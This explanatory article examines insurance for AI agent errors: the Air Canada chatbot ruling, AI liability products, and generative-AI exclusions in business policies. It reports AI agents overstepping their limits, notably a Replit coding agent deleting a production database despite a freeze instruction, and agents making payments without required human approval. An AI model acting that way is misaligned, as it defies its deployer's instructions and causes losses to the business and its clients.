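# Insurance for AI agent errors: does its price restrain autonomy?

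## How insurance can put a price on an AI agent's freedom to act

Insurance for AI agent errors covers losses that a business suffers or causes when an AI agent working for it makes a mistake. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as moving money or changing software, with little or no human review. The firm that puts the agent to work is its deployer, and the agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person's approval. A few specialist insurers and some start-ups now sell this insurance. Part of the interest in it comes from its possible effect on autonomy as well as the compensation it provides. If an agent with more autonomy costs more to insure, the deployer has a financial reason to limit that autonomy, even after the embarrassment of any one mistake has passed.

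The best-known case about who pays for such mistakes goes back to November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. According to the site's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. That was wrong, and a page linked in the same reply ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent the next three months exchanging emails with the airline.

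In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed its customer reasonable care to keep its statements accurate and had not taken that care, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

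The Air Canada chatbot was not an agent in the sense above, since it gave information and took no action. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, points out that the ruling doesn't even make clear whether the chatbot used AI. But the ruling does put the loss on the company that chose to use the software, and any role for insurance starts from that liability. The ruling also gives some reason to doubt that insurers will be the ones to restrain such software. In February 2023, a year before the ruling, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. One customer's complaint was enough to prompt this response, and the ruling doesn't mention an insurer.

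### What a policy contains

An insurance policy is a contract under which a business pays a premium, usually set for a year, and the insurer agrees to pay for certain losses. The premium has to cover the claims the insurer expects, its expenses and profit, and the cost of the capital it holds for bad years. The business bears the first part of each loss itself (the deductible), and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Some policies also set a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss. In the Financial Times' *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, from May 2025, a broker gave the example of a technology policy with a $5 million limit and a sublimit of $25,000 for AI. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy altogether. Conditions, in the NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, are the requirements a policyholder must uphold to qualify for payment. (The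 NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the association of US state insurance regulators.)

Cover also divides by whose loss it is. First-party cover is for damage to the policyholder's own money, systems or operations. Liability cover is for harm to other people who then claim against the policyholder, and it often includes the cost of lawyers. One agent can cause both kinds of loss. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. The database's owner has a first-party loss; if the owner's customers sue over missing records, that is a liability claim. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, a start-up in the business of AI insurance, which is worth remembering wherever the report turns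 from description to advocacy.)

Three standard kinds of business policy matter here:

- Commercial general liability (CGL) is the basic policy for harm to others. Colorado Lawyer's *Colorado CGL Coverage A Demystified* (2025) sets out its three parts: lawsuits over bodily injury and property damage, lawsuits over a list of named wrongs called personal and advertising injury, and medical expenses for accidents on the premises.
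- Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers clients' financial losses from mistakes in professional or technology services.
- Cyber insurance covers data breaches, ransomware, network outages and the cost of responding to them. It comes in first-party and liability forms, and the FTC's *Cyber Insurance*, guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission, advises businesses to consider whether they need one or both.

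Agent errors do not fit neatly into these types of policy. Moffatt lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, so the main part of a CGL policy would fit poorly and E&O would fit better. When an agent wires funds to the wrong account with no intruder involved, the error is not obviously a cyber attack.

### Who does what

The insurer promises to pay claims and carries the risk. It usually passes some of that risk to a reinsurer, which insures insurers. A managing general agent (MGA) designs, prices and sells policies while other insurers carry the risk. This arrangement is common in new lines of insurance where established insurers lack the technical knowledge. A broker finds cover for the customer but receives its commission from the insurer. In the United States, state regulators license insurers, collect their annual financial statements and require them to hold minimum capital.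 These rules concern whether an insurer can pay its claims, not how its customers run their AI agents.

Armilla, a start-up, developed the policies described in the Financial Times article and assesses the AI systems they cover. Chaucer and other insurers at Lloyd's of London carry the risk, and Lockton, a broker, offers the policies to its clients. So the company that examines an AI system most closely need not be the one that stands to lose most when the system fails.

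### From a failure to a change in permissions

The argument that insurance restrains agents depends on a chain of events that can break at any step. An agent fails and somebody bears a loss. The loss becomes a claim, and the insurer learns from it and changes its price or terms. The deployer responds by narrowing the agent's permissions or adding more human review.

First, the law or a contract has to place the loss on someone who can pay. A deployer automatically bears the loss when an agent wrecks its own database, but it may not when the agent harms outsiders. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued that companies that expect no liability have no reason to buy insurance for the harm they do to others. They added that making insurance compulsory would not fix this, because premiums would not track risk if companies were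 not liable for the harm.

There are several ways for US law to assign that cost. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, list four:

- negligence, for failing to take reasonable care;
- products liability, for selling a defective product;
- the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which makes people pay for harm from unusually risky undertakings even when they were careful;
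- *respondeat superior*, the rule that employers answer for wrongs their employees commit at work, which they think could plausibly extend to AI agents.

Deployers could be liable if they knew, or should have known, a system's limits and used it in an unreasonably dangerous way. Liability doesn't help if the liable party is "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay.

Next, the loss has to lead to a claim. The policy must cover it, it must exceed the deductible, and the policyholder must choose to report it, which a firm worried about its next premium may not do. Air Canada's C$812 loss would almost certainly have been below any deductible a large airline is likely to carry. It might not have been covered anyway. Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered the loss only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. Insurers may therefore never hear about small,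 steady errors.

Insurers learn little from a claim without records of what the agent did, what permissions it had, and whether anyone approved its actions. Trout and colleagues write that without such logs, claims assessors have little more than the policyholder's own account. They also warn that claims data can take a year or more to reach pricing and safety standards, by which time the agent may be running on a different model. But insurers can assess risk at the outset by asking whether a system recommends actions or executes them and how much human oversight it gets, and by testing it.

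The insurer then has to use what it has learned to set prices based on the features of each deployment. If it raises prices equally for every company in the trade, a deployer can't lower its premium by adding a human check.

Whether the deployer acts depends partly on the sums involved. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent pays 100,000 invoices a year and sends one in 20,000 to the wrong account, losing $30,000 each time. That makes five losses a year, totaling $150,000. With a deductible of $10,000 per loss, the firm bears $50,000 and the insurer $100,000, so the premium must be at least $100,000. A clerk could halve the errors by checking every invoice at 50 cents each, or $50,000 a year.

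| | Firm's yearly saving from the check | Cost of the check | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $75,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Insured, premium falls to match | $75,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Insured, premium stays the same | $25,000 | $50,000 | No |

In the last row, the insurer cannot see the check or ignores it, and the firm saves only on deductibles. Insurance then leads the firm to drop a precaution it would otherwise have paid for, a problem known as moral hazard. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) therefore analyses insurers who have information about their customers' behaviour separately from those who lack it. The table does not show that, in real companies, the team that sets an agent's permissions may never see the insurance bill.

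### Price, conditions and refusal

If insurance costs more for a freer agent, the deployer can still decide that the freedom is worth the money. An insurer can also require a specific practice as a condition of cover. One candidate is the "rule of two", which Trout and colleagues mention as a best practice that underwriters (the people who decide whether to insure a risk, and on what terms) might expect an applicant to know. Under this rule, an agent may have permission for at most two of three things: processing untrusted input, reading non-public data, and communicating externally or making significant internal changes. An insurer that wrote the rule into its policies would limit autonomy directly, and a deployer that broke it would risk having a claim denied.

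Insurers can also refuse coverage. An executive at Chaucer told the Financial Times that the company would not cover AI systems it judged excessively prone to breakdown. Refusal can keep an agent from being used where a client or lender requires proof of insurance. Otherwise, the deployer can run the same agent uninsured, and the insurer gives up any influence it had.

### More care, or less activity

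A deployer can restrain an agent by taking more care over each task or by giving it fewer tasks. For example, a deployer takes more care by having a person approve every payment, and reduces the agent's activity by removing its access to the payment system or reserving large invoices for staff. The distinction goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). His later survey illustrates it with driving, where speed is a matter of care and the decision to drive at all is a matter of activity.

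The two respond differently to the law. In the model in Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, someone engages in an activity *z* times and gets a benefit *b(z)* from it. Each time, they spend *x* on care and face a probability *p(x)* of causing harm *h*. Society does best when

*b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)*

is as large as possible. Under strict liability the injurer pays for all harm, careful or not, so their private calculation is the same as society's and they choose the right amount of both care and activity. Under a negligence rule they pay only if they took less than due care. They therefore take due care, but each further act costs them only *x*, when its true cost is *x + p(x)h*. The result is too much activity.

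Suppose the money that the invoice agent misdirects belongs to clients. With the clerk's check in place, each invoice costs the deployer 50 cents in care and its clients an expected 75 cents in losses. Under a negligence rule, a deployer that takes this care is not liable for those losses. It pays only the 50 cents, so it will have the agent process invoices even when doing so is worth less than the full $1.25.

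Liability insurance has the same gap, because a premium can pass on only the costs that the law puts on the policyholder. Moffatt's case was about negligence, so the court asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. Under that rule, a well-priced policy can reward a deployer for checking its agent's work but gives it much less reason to limit how much work the agent does. Some of the missing cost still shows up in claims, because courts make mistakes and firms sometimes fall below the standard. Even then, the premium can restrain use only if it rises with use. Trout and colleagues call revenue and company size crude proxies and would rather measure AI usage itself, since a premium based on revenue does not change when an agent's workload doubles.

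Researchers disagree about whether insurers will restrain agents. Trout (2026), drawing on research he finished before joining AIUC, argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers have considerable room to reduce harm and improve how firms manage AI risk, provided public policy steers the market. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers are unlikely to model many of the most significant AI risks accurately or to get their customers to take meaningful steps against them.

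## Insurance sold for AI and agent errors since 2024

Insurers can restrain AI agents only through the policies they sell, and so far few such policies exist. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list 14 products with affirmative cover, meaning it names AI losses as insured. They relied on sellers' public statements and warn that they would have found substantially less cover if they had counted only contract wording. Sellers also wrote most of the descriptions below, so the same warning applies to those.

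### Performance warranties

The oldest type of AI insurance pays when a model scores below an agreed level. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold it since 2018, when it insured a fraud-detection model, and now calls it aiSure. In one common form, an AI vendor guarantees its model's performance to a customer, and Munich Re covers the compensation the vendor owes if the model falls short. Another form, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, covers a company's own losses from AI that it built or bought. Neither form requires anyone to win a lawsuit before it pays.

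In March 2026, The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reported that the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic had teamed up with Munich Re to offer up to €15 million of cover for AI mistakes. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting gave the example of a promise that a tool will catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. To judge whether such a promise is realistic, the insurer needs past data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes.

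That works well for a model that makes thousands of similar predictions, each of which later proves right or wrong. An agent that edits databases or negotiates with suppliers leaves a much messier record. The trigger also doesn't depend on whether a person approved the agent's actions. Munich Re describes this insurance as suited to frequent, low-cost errors.

Armilla's first product was also a warranty, backed by Chaucer, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re, according to Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) gives a rare public price for it. The buyer of an AI model pays a premium of 3% to 5% of the model's subscription price, with no deductible, and can recover at most the model's annual cost. A firm with a $200,000 subscription would pay $6,000 to $10,000 for up to $200,000 of cover.

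Armilla also charged $10,000 to $20,000 to assess the model, though one assessment could serve several customers. For the first customer of this size, the assessment would have cost at least as much as a year's insurance. The warranty excluded cyberattacks, data unlike the data Armilla had tested, and vendor changes that altered the model's performance. In these sample terms, the premium depends on the price of the software, and a buyer gets no discount for having staff check the model's answers.

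### Liability policies

Armilla followed the warranty with a liability policy in April 2025, first in North America. It had designed both products during a 2023 accelerator programme at Lloyd's, according to the insurance market's *Armilla AI*. The policy pays legal costs and damages when an AI system's underperformance harms someone else. Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* gives hallucinations and critical errors as examples. Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex back the policy.

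In January 2026, Armilla (2026) announced that it had raised the limit to $25 million per organization. According to its product page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, that is the most a customer can recover in total, and the limit for any one model is $5 million. A customer with a single insured model can therefore recover at most $5 million. Insurers keep limits low partly because they fear that one faulty model could produce claims from many customers at once.

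Testudo, a managing general agent that began selling cover in January 2026, insures businesses that use generative AI. Apollo, Atrium and QBE carry the risk, and Atrium gives a limit of $9.25 million per customer. The policy covers claims by outsiders over what the AI produces. Founder Shield's *Generative AI Liability Insurance*, a broker's guide to the policy, lists claims over financial losses, copyright, leaked data, injuries and damaged property. Lawyers' fees count against the limit, so $2 million of legal defence would leave a customer with the full limit $7.25 million for damages.

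Most of Founder Shield's examples concern wrong answers, such as an airline chatbot inventing a refund policy. In one example closer to an agent's work, a scheduling tool approves a heavy lift onto concrete that has not yet set, and the slab cracks. The policy does not cover companies that sell AI products, ordinary cyberattacks or intentional misuse.

### Cover tied to certification

AIUC, which launched in July 2025, sells insurance together with an audit. An AI company has its agents tested against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, and becomes eligible for insurance if they pass. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, became the first company with a policy based on this standard. ElevenLabs announced that customers could now insure its voice agents "and their actions", but the only example of a loss in the announcement is an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

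ElevenLabs did not name the insurer, the limit or the premium. Leung and colleagues list a $50 million limit for AIUC's policy, which would be the largest published limit for AI liability, but AIUC does not appear to confirm the figure on its website. By their count, AIUC's policy covers 44 of the 55 kinds of AI threat they studied, more than any other product, while Armilla's liability policy covers 30 and aiSure covers 12. These counts rest on public statements about the products, so they may partly measure how broadly each company describes its product.

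### Additions to existing policies

Established insurers have mostly added AI to policies they already sold. AXA XL, part of the French insurer AXA, added generative AI to its cyber policy in October 2024. According to the website AgentInsured, Counterpart did the same for its professional liability cover in November 2025. HSB, which belongs to Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Leung and colleagues give no limit for AXA XL's or HSB's cover. In September 2026, CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*), an addition that concerns what a model produces more than what an agent does.

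These additions often come with a low sublimit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $500,000 limit on AI claims within a $5 million cyber policy. A cyber policy may also not apply when a company's own agent deletes records using a login the company gave it, because there was no intruder.

In April 2026, Cowbell, which insures small and mid-sized businesses, launched a cyber policy that names AI incidents and has limits of up to $10 million (Cowbell, 2026). In November it announced a separate AI liability policy for businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, available from January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists the events that trigger this policy, including an AI tool exceeding its authorized scope or acting without required approval.

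The policy covers the customer's own losses as well as claims by others. It may reimburse money the customer cannot recover after an unapproved payment, or the usage charges of an agent stuck in a loop. Another new entrant, the start-up Harbor, plans to monitor its customers' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

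| Product | On sale from | Who carries the risk | Highest published limit | Names agents' actions? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure, through Mosaic | 2026 (aiSure itself: 2018) | Mosaic and Munich Re | €15 million | No | The Royal Gazette |
| Armilla warranty | By June 2024 | Chaucer, Greenlight Re, Swiss Re | Annual cost of the model | No | One80 Intermediaries |
| Armilla liability | April 2025 | Chaucer, AXIS Capital, Convex | $5 million per model, $25 million in total | Yes | Armilla |
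| Testudo | January 2026 | Apollo, Atrium, QBE | $9.25 million | Mostly outputs | Atrium |
| ElevenLabs' policy through AIUC | February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | ElevenLabs |
| Cowbell AI liability | January 2027 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Insurance Journal |

### Which agent mistakes Armilla's policy pays for

The published descriptions of Armilla's liability policy together list three kinds of agent mistake: incorrect decisions, improper use of tools, and failures to escalate. An agent fails to escalate when it acts alone on a decision it should have handed to a person. For example, a retailer's customer service agent might pay a $5,000 refund by itself after being told to pass every refund above $500 to a manager. This mistake has the most to do with autonomy of the three, because the agent makes a decision that its deployer had reserved for a human.

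A mistake of one of these kinds leads to a payout only if someone outside the company has a claim against it and the agent has underperformed. The second condition appears in Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance*. The product page gives the example of a procurement firm whose policy sets a target for order accuracy. The firm's agent falls below the target and places clients' orders with the wrong suppliers, and the policy covers the clients' claims for their extra costs.

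Coverage depends heavily on that target. The invoice agent from the previous section misdirects five payments a year. Suppose the money belongs to clients and the policy's target allows ten errors a year. The clients would lose $150,000, but the policy would probably pay nothing because the agent made fewer errors than the target allows. If a bad software update raised the number of errors to 20, the agent would miss the target and the policy could cover the clients' claims. The result in a real case would depend on the policy's wording.

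A policy like this mainly insures against an agent performing worse than expected. The deployer still bears the cost of expected errors, so it has a reason to keep checking the agent's work. But the insurer has little reason to press for fewer of those errors.

The policy also excludes the deployer's own losses, so it would not have paid to restore the database that Replit's coding agent deleted. Cowbell's policy is broader on this point. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of the company's scenarios, in which an agent misreads approval statuses and pays for cancelled orders without human sign-off. A supplier then goes into liquidation, and some of the money cannot be recovered.

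Armilla's and Cowbell's policies share a weakness as restraints on autonomy. An agent can fail to escalate, or act without required approval, only if its deployer has set a rule about when to ask a person. A retailer that lets its agent pay refunds of any size has no such rule for the agent to break, but its losses might still be covered as incorrect decisions or inaccurate outputs. So naming these failures in a policy does not make broad permissions more expensive unless the insurer charges more for those permissions.

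### What is public about prices and claims

Apart from the 2024 warranty terms, almost nothing is public about what this insurance costs. Munich Re says that a model's quality and stability determine the premium but gives no figures. Founder Shield lists the factors behind Testudo's prices, including what the AI does, whether customers deal with it directly, and the company's revenue and industry. Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026) that the firm can produce a quote within an hour from high-level factors such as the provider of the underlying model. That leaves little time to learn what a particular agent may do without approval.

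Leung and colleagues found that premiums for public products did not appear to depend on how a customer configures its agents, in particular whether they have the combination of permissions that the "rule of two" forbids. Cowbell may be the first to change this. It says it will assess how much authority a customer's AI tools have, but it has not said how much this will affect the premium.

Part of the reason for the secrecy is legal. Cowbell and Testudo sell their policies on a "non-admitted" or "surplus lines" basis, which means the insurer doesn't need a licence in the customer's state. Such insurers generally don't have to file their prices with state regulators, whereas insurers selling standard policies often do.

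A price that few people can see gives companies little guidance on how much autonomy to allow an agent. A manager deciding whether to stop reviewing an agent's refunds would need two quotes, one with the review and one without, because a single total for the whole policy doesn't show how much the review changes the premium. Other companies can't learn from a private quote either. If insurers publicly charged 20% more for agents that make payments on their own, a firm could take that into account while designing its agent, before it applied for insurance. Without published prices, outsiders also can't tell whether premiums rise after a well-known failure.

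Information about sales and claims is just as scarce. None of the sellers appears to publish how many AI policies it has sold or how much it has paid out. Armilla reports more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, but an evaluation need not lead to a policy. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting said that the performance warranty is backed by claims experience but gave no numbers. In a paper on AI lawsuits, Armilla acknowledges that there is no historical data on AI failures and claims. Its chief executive told Thaler (2025) that the company can instead examine a model and project how likely it is to fail. Outsiders can't check those projections because there is no public record of claims.

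### How the market compares with cyber insurance

Munich Re estimated that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). There seems to be no public total for AI insurance. If premiums were 4% of the subscription price, as in the warranty terms, customers would need to insure about $3.75 billion of AI subscriptions a year for the market to reach 1% of the size of cyber insurance.

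AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, whose company had just launched its AI agent liability insurance, predicted that the market for such insurance would reach $500 billion by 2030 (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). That is about 18 times the size of the cyber insurance market that Munich Re, which sells both kinds of insurance, expects in the same year (about $28 billion).

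The evidence of demand is much more modest. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* cites a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, in which 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers signalled a need for dedicated generative AI cover, though they could do so without paying for a policy. Investors have put $40 million into AIUC, according to Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, and $10 million into Harbor, but they are betting on future customers. A deployer without a policy has no premium to lower by limiting its agents.

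## AI exclusions in existing policies

Few deployers have bought AI insurance, but many hold general liability, E&O or cyber policies that don't mention AI. If an agent causes a kind of loss that such a policy covers, and no exclusion applies, the insurer may have to pay, which is known as silent cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports AIUC's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies. The estimate can only be rough, because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI. AIUC also has a commercial interest in it, because it sells AI insurance.

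Silent cover weakens the restraint on agents. An insurer that doesn't know about a customer's agents charges the same premium whether or not a person checks their work. The invoice agent's deployer was in this position. Its premium stayed the same, so it had no reason to pay for a check that it would have bought without insurance.

Insurers dislike silent cover because they carry the risk without charging for it. In February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks, as quoted in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Insurers also worry about many claims arriving together. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system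 that passes a whole defective production run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

Insurers faced a similar problem with "silent cyber". After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, they realized they might have to pay for hacking losses under policies written without hacking in mind. A 2019 Lloyd's bulletin required insurers to make clear whether their policies covered cyber losses. Exclusions and explicit grants of cover then took several years to spread, and cyber became a separate market. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) argues that AI risk will probably be harder to separate from other cover. A cyber loss usually starts with a distinct event such as a ransomware attack, whereas an AI system's output becomes part of what the company does, such as giving advice or hiring people.

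### The three standard endorsements

An endorsement is a page that changes a policy's standard wording. In the United States much of that wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. ISO forms underpin about 82% of US property and casualty policies, according to the law firm Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. In January 2026 three optional ISO endorsements for generative AI became available to insurers:

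- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. It therefore affects both kinds of lawsuit that a CGL policy covers.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes libel and some copying in advertisements.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form that covers harm from a firm's products and finished work.

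ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the CG 40 48 form, fits on one page. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints all three forms. All of them exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI and define it as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". The definition gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but the list is open-ended.

This definition may not include agents. A senior UK underwriter told Insurance Insider that the US endorsements deal with chatbots and generative AI but don't effectively cover AI agents. The definition refers to content, while an agent does damage by acting. But an agent built on a language model acts by generating text or code, including the commands it sends to other software, so an insurer would have a good argument that the definition fits. Some insurers have removed the doubt by naming autonomous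 agents in their own definitions, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", the US trade association for independent insurance agents.

### How far "arising out of" may reach

The forms don't specify how large a part AI must play in the harm. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

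*What construction companies should know*, a guide from the broker Gallagher, gives an example that bears more directly on autonomy. Staff review and approve an AI-assisted drawing that contains an error, and a structure fails. The insurer may still argue that the loss arose out of generative AI. On that reading, CG 40 47 treats a drawing tool whose every output an engineer signs the same way as an agent that works unsupervised. A deployer would have to keep AI out of the job to keep its cover, because adding a human check would not be enough.

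Courts may not read these exclusions that broadly, because US courts generally resolve ambiguous wording against the insurer. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret them. Until one does, the wording may discourage firms from keeping detailed logs of what their agents did. Such logs help a firm find and fix mistakes, but they can also help its insurer prove that a loss arose out of AI.

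### W.R. Berkley's broader exclusion

The US insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors and officers (D&O), E&O and fiduciary liability policies. (D&O insurance covers claims against a company's leaders over how they run it.) Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the central phrase, which excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also applies to a policyholder's AI policies and procedures and its failure to spot AI-made content from a third party.

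Berkley's exclusion goes further than the ISO forms in two ways. It applies to all AI, including non-generative systems. And, as CSIS points out, because it includes the word "alleged", a deployer could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved.

### Two agent errors under the new wording

Suppose a property management firm has an agent sort its tenants' repair requests. The agent mistakes a report of a broken stair for a duplicate and closes it, and a visitor falls and breaks a hip. Compare this with the invoice agent, which sends $30,000 of a client's money to the wrong account. The likely results, which in a real case would depend on the full policy and the facts, are these:

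| Policy | Visitor falls on the stair | Client loses $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CGL without an AI exclusion | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| CGL with CG 40 47 | Insurer can dispute cover | Probably not covered |
| CGL with CG 40 48 | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| E&O without an AI exclusion | Usually not covered | Possibly covered |
| E&O with Berkley's exclusion | Usually not covered | Insurer can refuse |

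CG 40 47 could leave the first firm to pay the injured visitor itself, even though businesses buy general liability insurance for claims like a fall on a badly kept stair. CG 35 08 would not affect this claim, because the fall had nothing to do with a product or a finished job.

The ISO forms don't remove any cover the second firm had. Its client's loss, like Moffatt's, was purely financial, so the CGL policy probably never covered the claim. An E&O policy fits the claim better, although cover is uncertain even when the policy doesn't mention AI. In a guide for risk managers, the insurer Chubb tells buyers to pay close attention to whether an AI-generated error counts as part of their "professional services". Berkley's exclusion would rule out cover for the firm. So for agents that mostly handle money and records, exclusions in E&O policies matter much more than the ISO forms, which have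 attracted most of the attention.

How a plaintiff words a claim also matters. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that insurers usually classify a claim by its legal nature, regardless of the technology involved. The visitor's lawyer could sue over a neglected stair without mentioning software. Under CG 40 47, the insurer would then have to show that generative AI played a part.

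### Filings, approvals and policies

Insurers selling standard policies in the United States generally file new wording with state regulators before using it. By April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a firm's main liability policy reaches its limit, according to filing data that the company Insuraviews collected and Big "I" summarized. Seven insurers made over 60% of the filings.

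Regulators have rarely blocked AI exclusions. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Insuraviews reported a much lower approval rate, just over 41%, for forms filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026, but a disapproval rate below 1%. The two approval rates may differ mainly because of filings that were still pending. Counting only filings that were approved or disapproved, Insuraviews' numbers imply an approval rate above 97%.

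When regulators did reject an exclusion, their reasons included overly broad language, a missing or inadequate definition of generative AI, and conflicts with state AI laws. None of these reasons concerns whether firms would then use AI more carefully.

An insurer can have a form approved without attaching it to any policy. Rosanes (2026) gets this wrong in the headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, which is based on a count of 2,369 state filing records in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance seller that found 4,078 such records in total by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. One insurer can account for dozens of these records by filing a single form across the country, and none of them shows how many customers have the exclusion. Big "I" describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that the insurer may use on every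 policy, on a few risky ones or not at all.

The limited evidence suggests that insurers had attached few of these forms by mid-2026. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Sources told Insurance Insider in June that they did not often see the exclusions in use, partly because competition for customers makes insurers reluctant to offer less cover. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells cover for the gap the exclusions leave, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately.

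The filing data also leave out part of the market, because surplus lines insurers generally sell outside the state filing system. Some of these insurers have already added AI exclusions to their policies. Fenwick also warns that an insurer can narrow its cover without a conspicuous AI exclusion, for example by changing a definition in the basic policy. A customer may not find out until it makes a claim.

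In August 2026 Claims Journal reported that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE, for example, still covers AI-related events that lead to conventional cyber incidents. But some in the industry were discussing narrower exclusions, including for failures that hit many companies at once. Another idea is that when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision by itself, some insurers may class this as a non-cyber event. That would come closer than any ISO form to excluding autonomy itself.

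### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues conducted the widest survey of what insurers cover and exclude. They listed 55 threats to or from AI systems, such as hallucination, data poisoning and rogue agents, and compared them with 26 insurance products: 14 with affirmative cover, six older lines such as cyber and E&O, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people separately judged each of the 1,430 pairs on public evidence, using language models to find sources and check consistency. They discussed any disagreements and chose the more cautious answer if they still could not agree.

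| Position on the threat | Pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | – |

Two entries account for 72 of the 91 exclusions. Berkley's absolute exclusion rules out coverage for 39 threats, and a group of E&O exclusions for design professionals, such as architects and engineers, rules out coverage for 33. The ISO endorsements account for only three, because the coders counted only threats that the published wording directly captures. Leung and colleagues expect these endorsements to exclude more in practice.

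The table is a poor guide to how much coverage a typical business has lost. It gives a niche policy the same weight as an ISO form that any US insurer using ISO wording can adopt, and some of the threats overlap heavily. The evidence dates from May 2026 and includes no signed policies or claims data.

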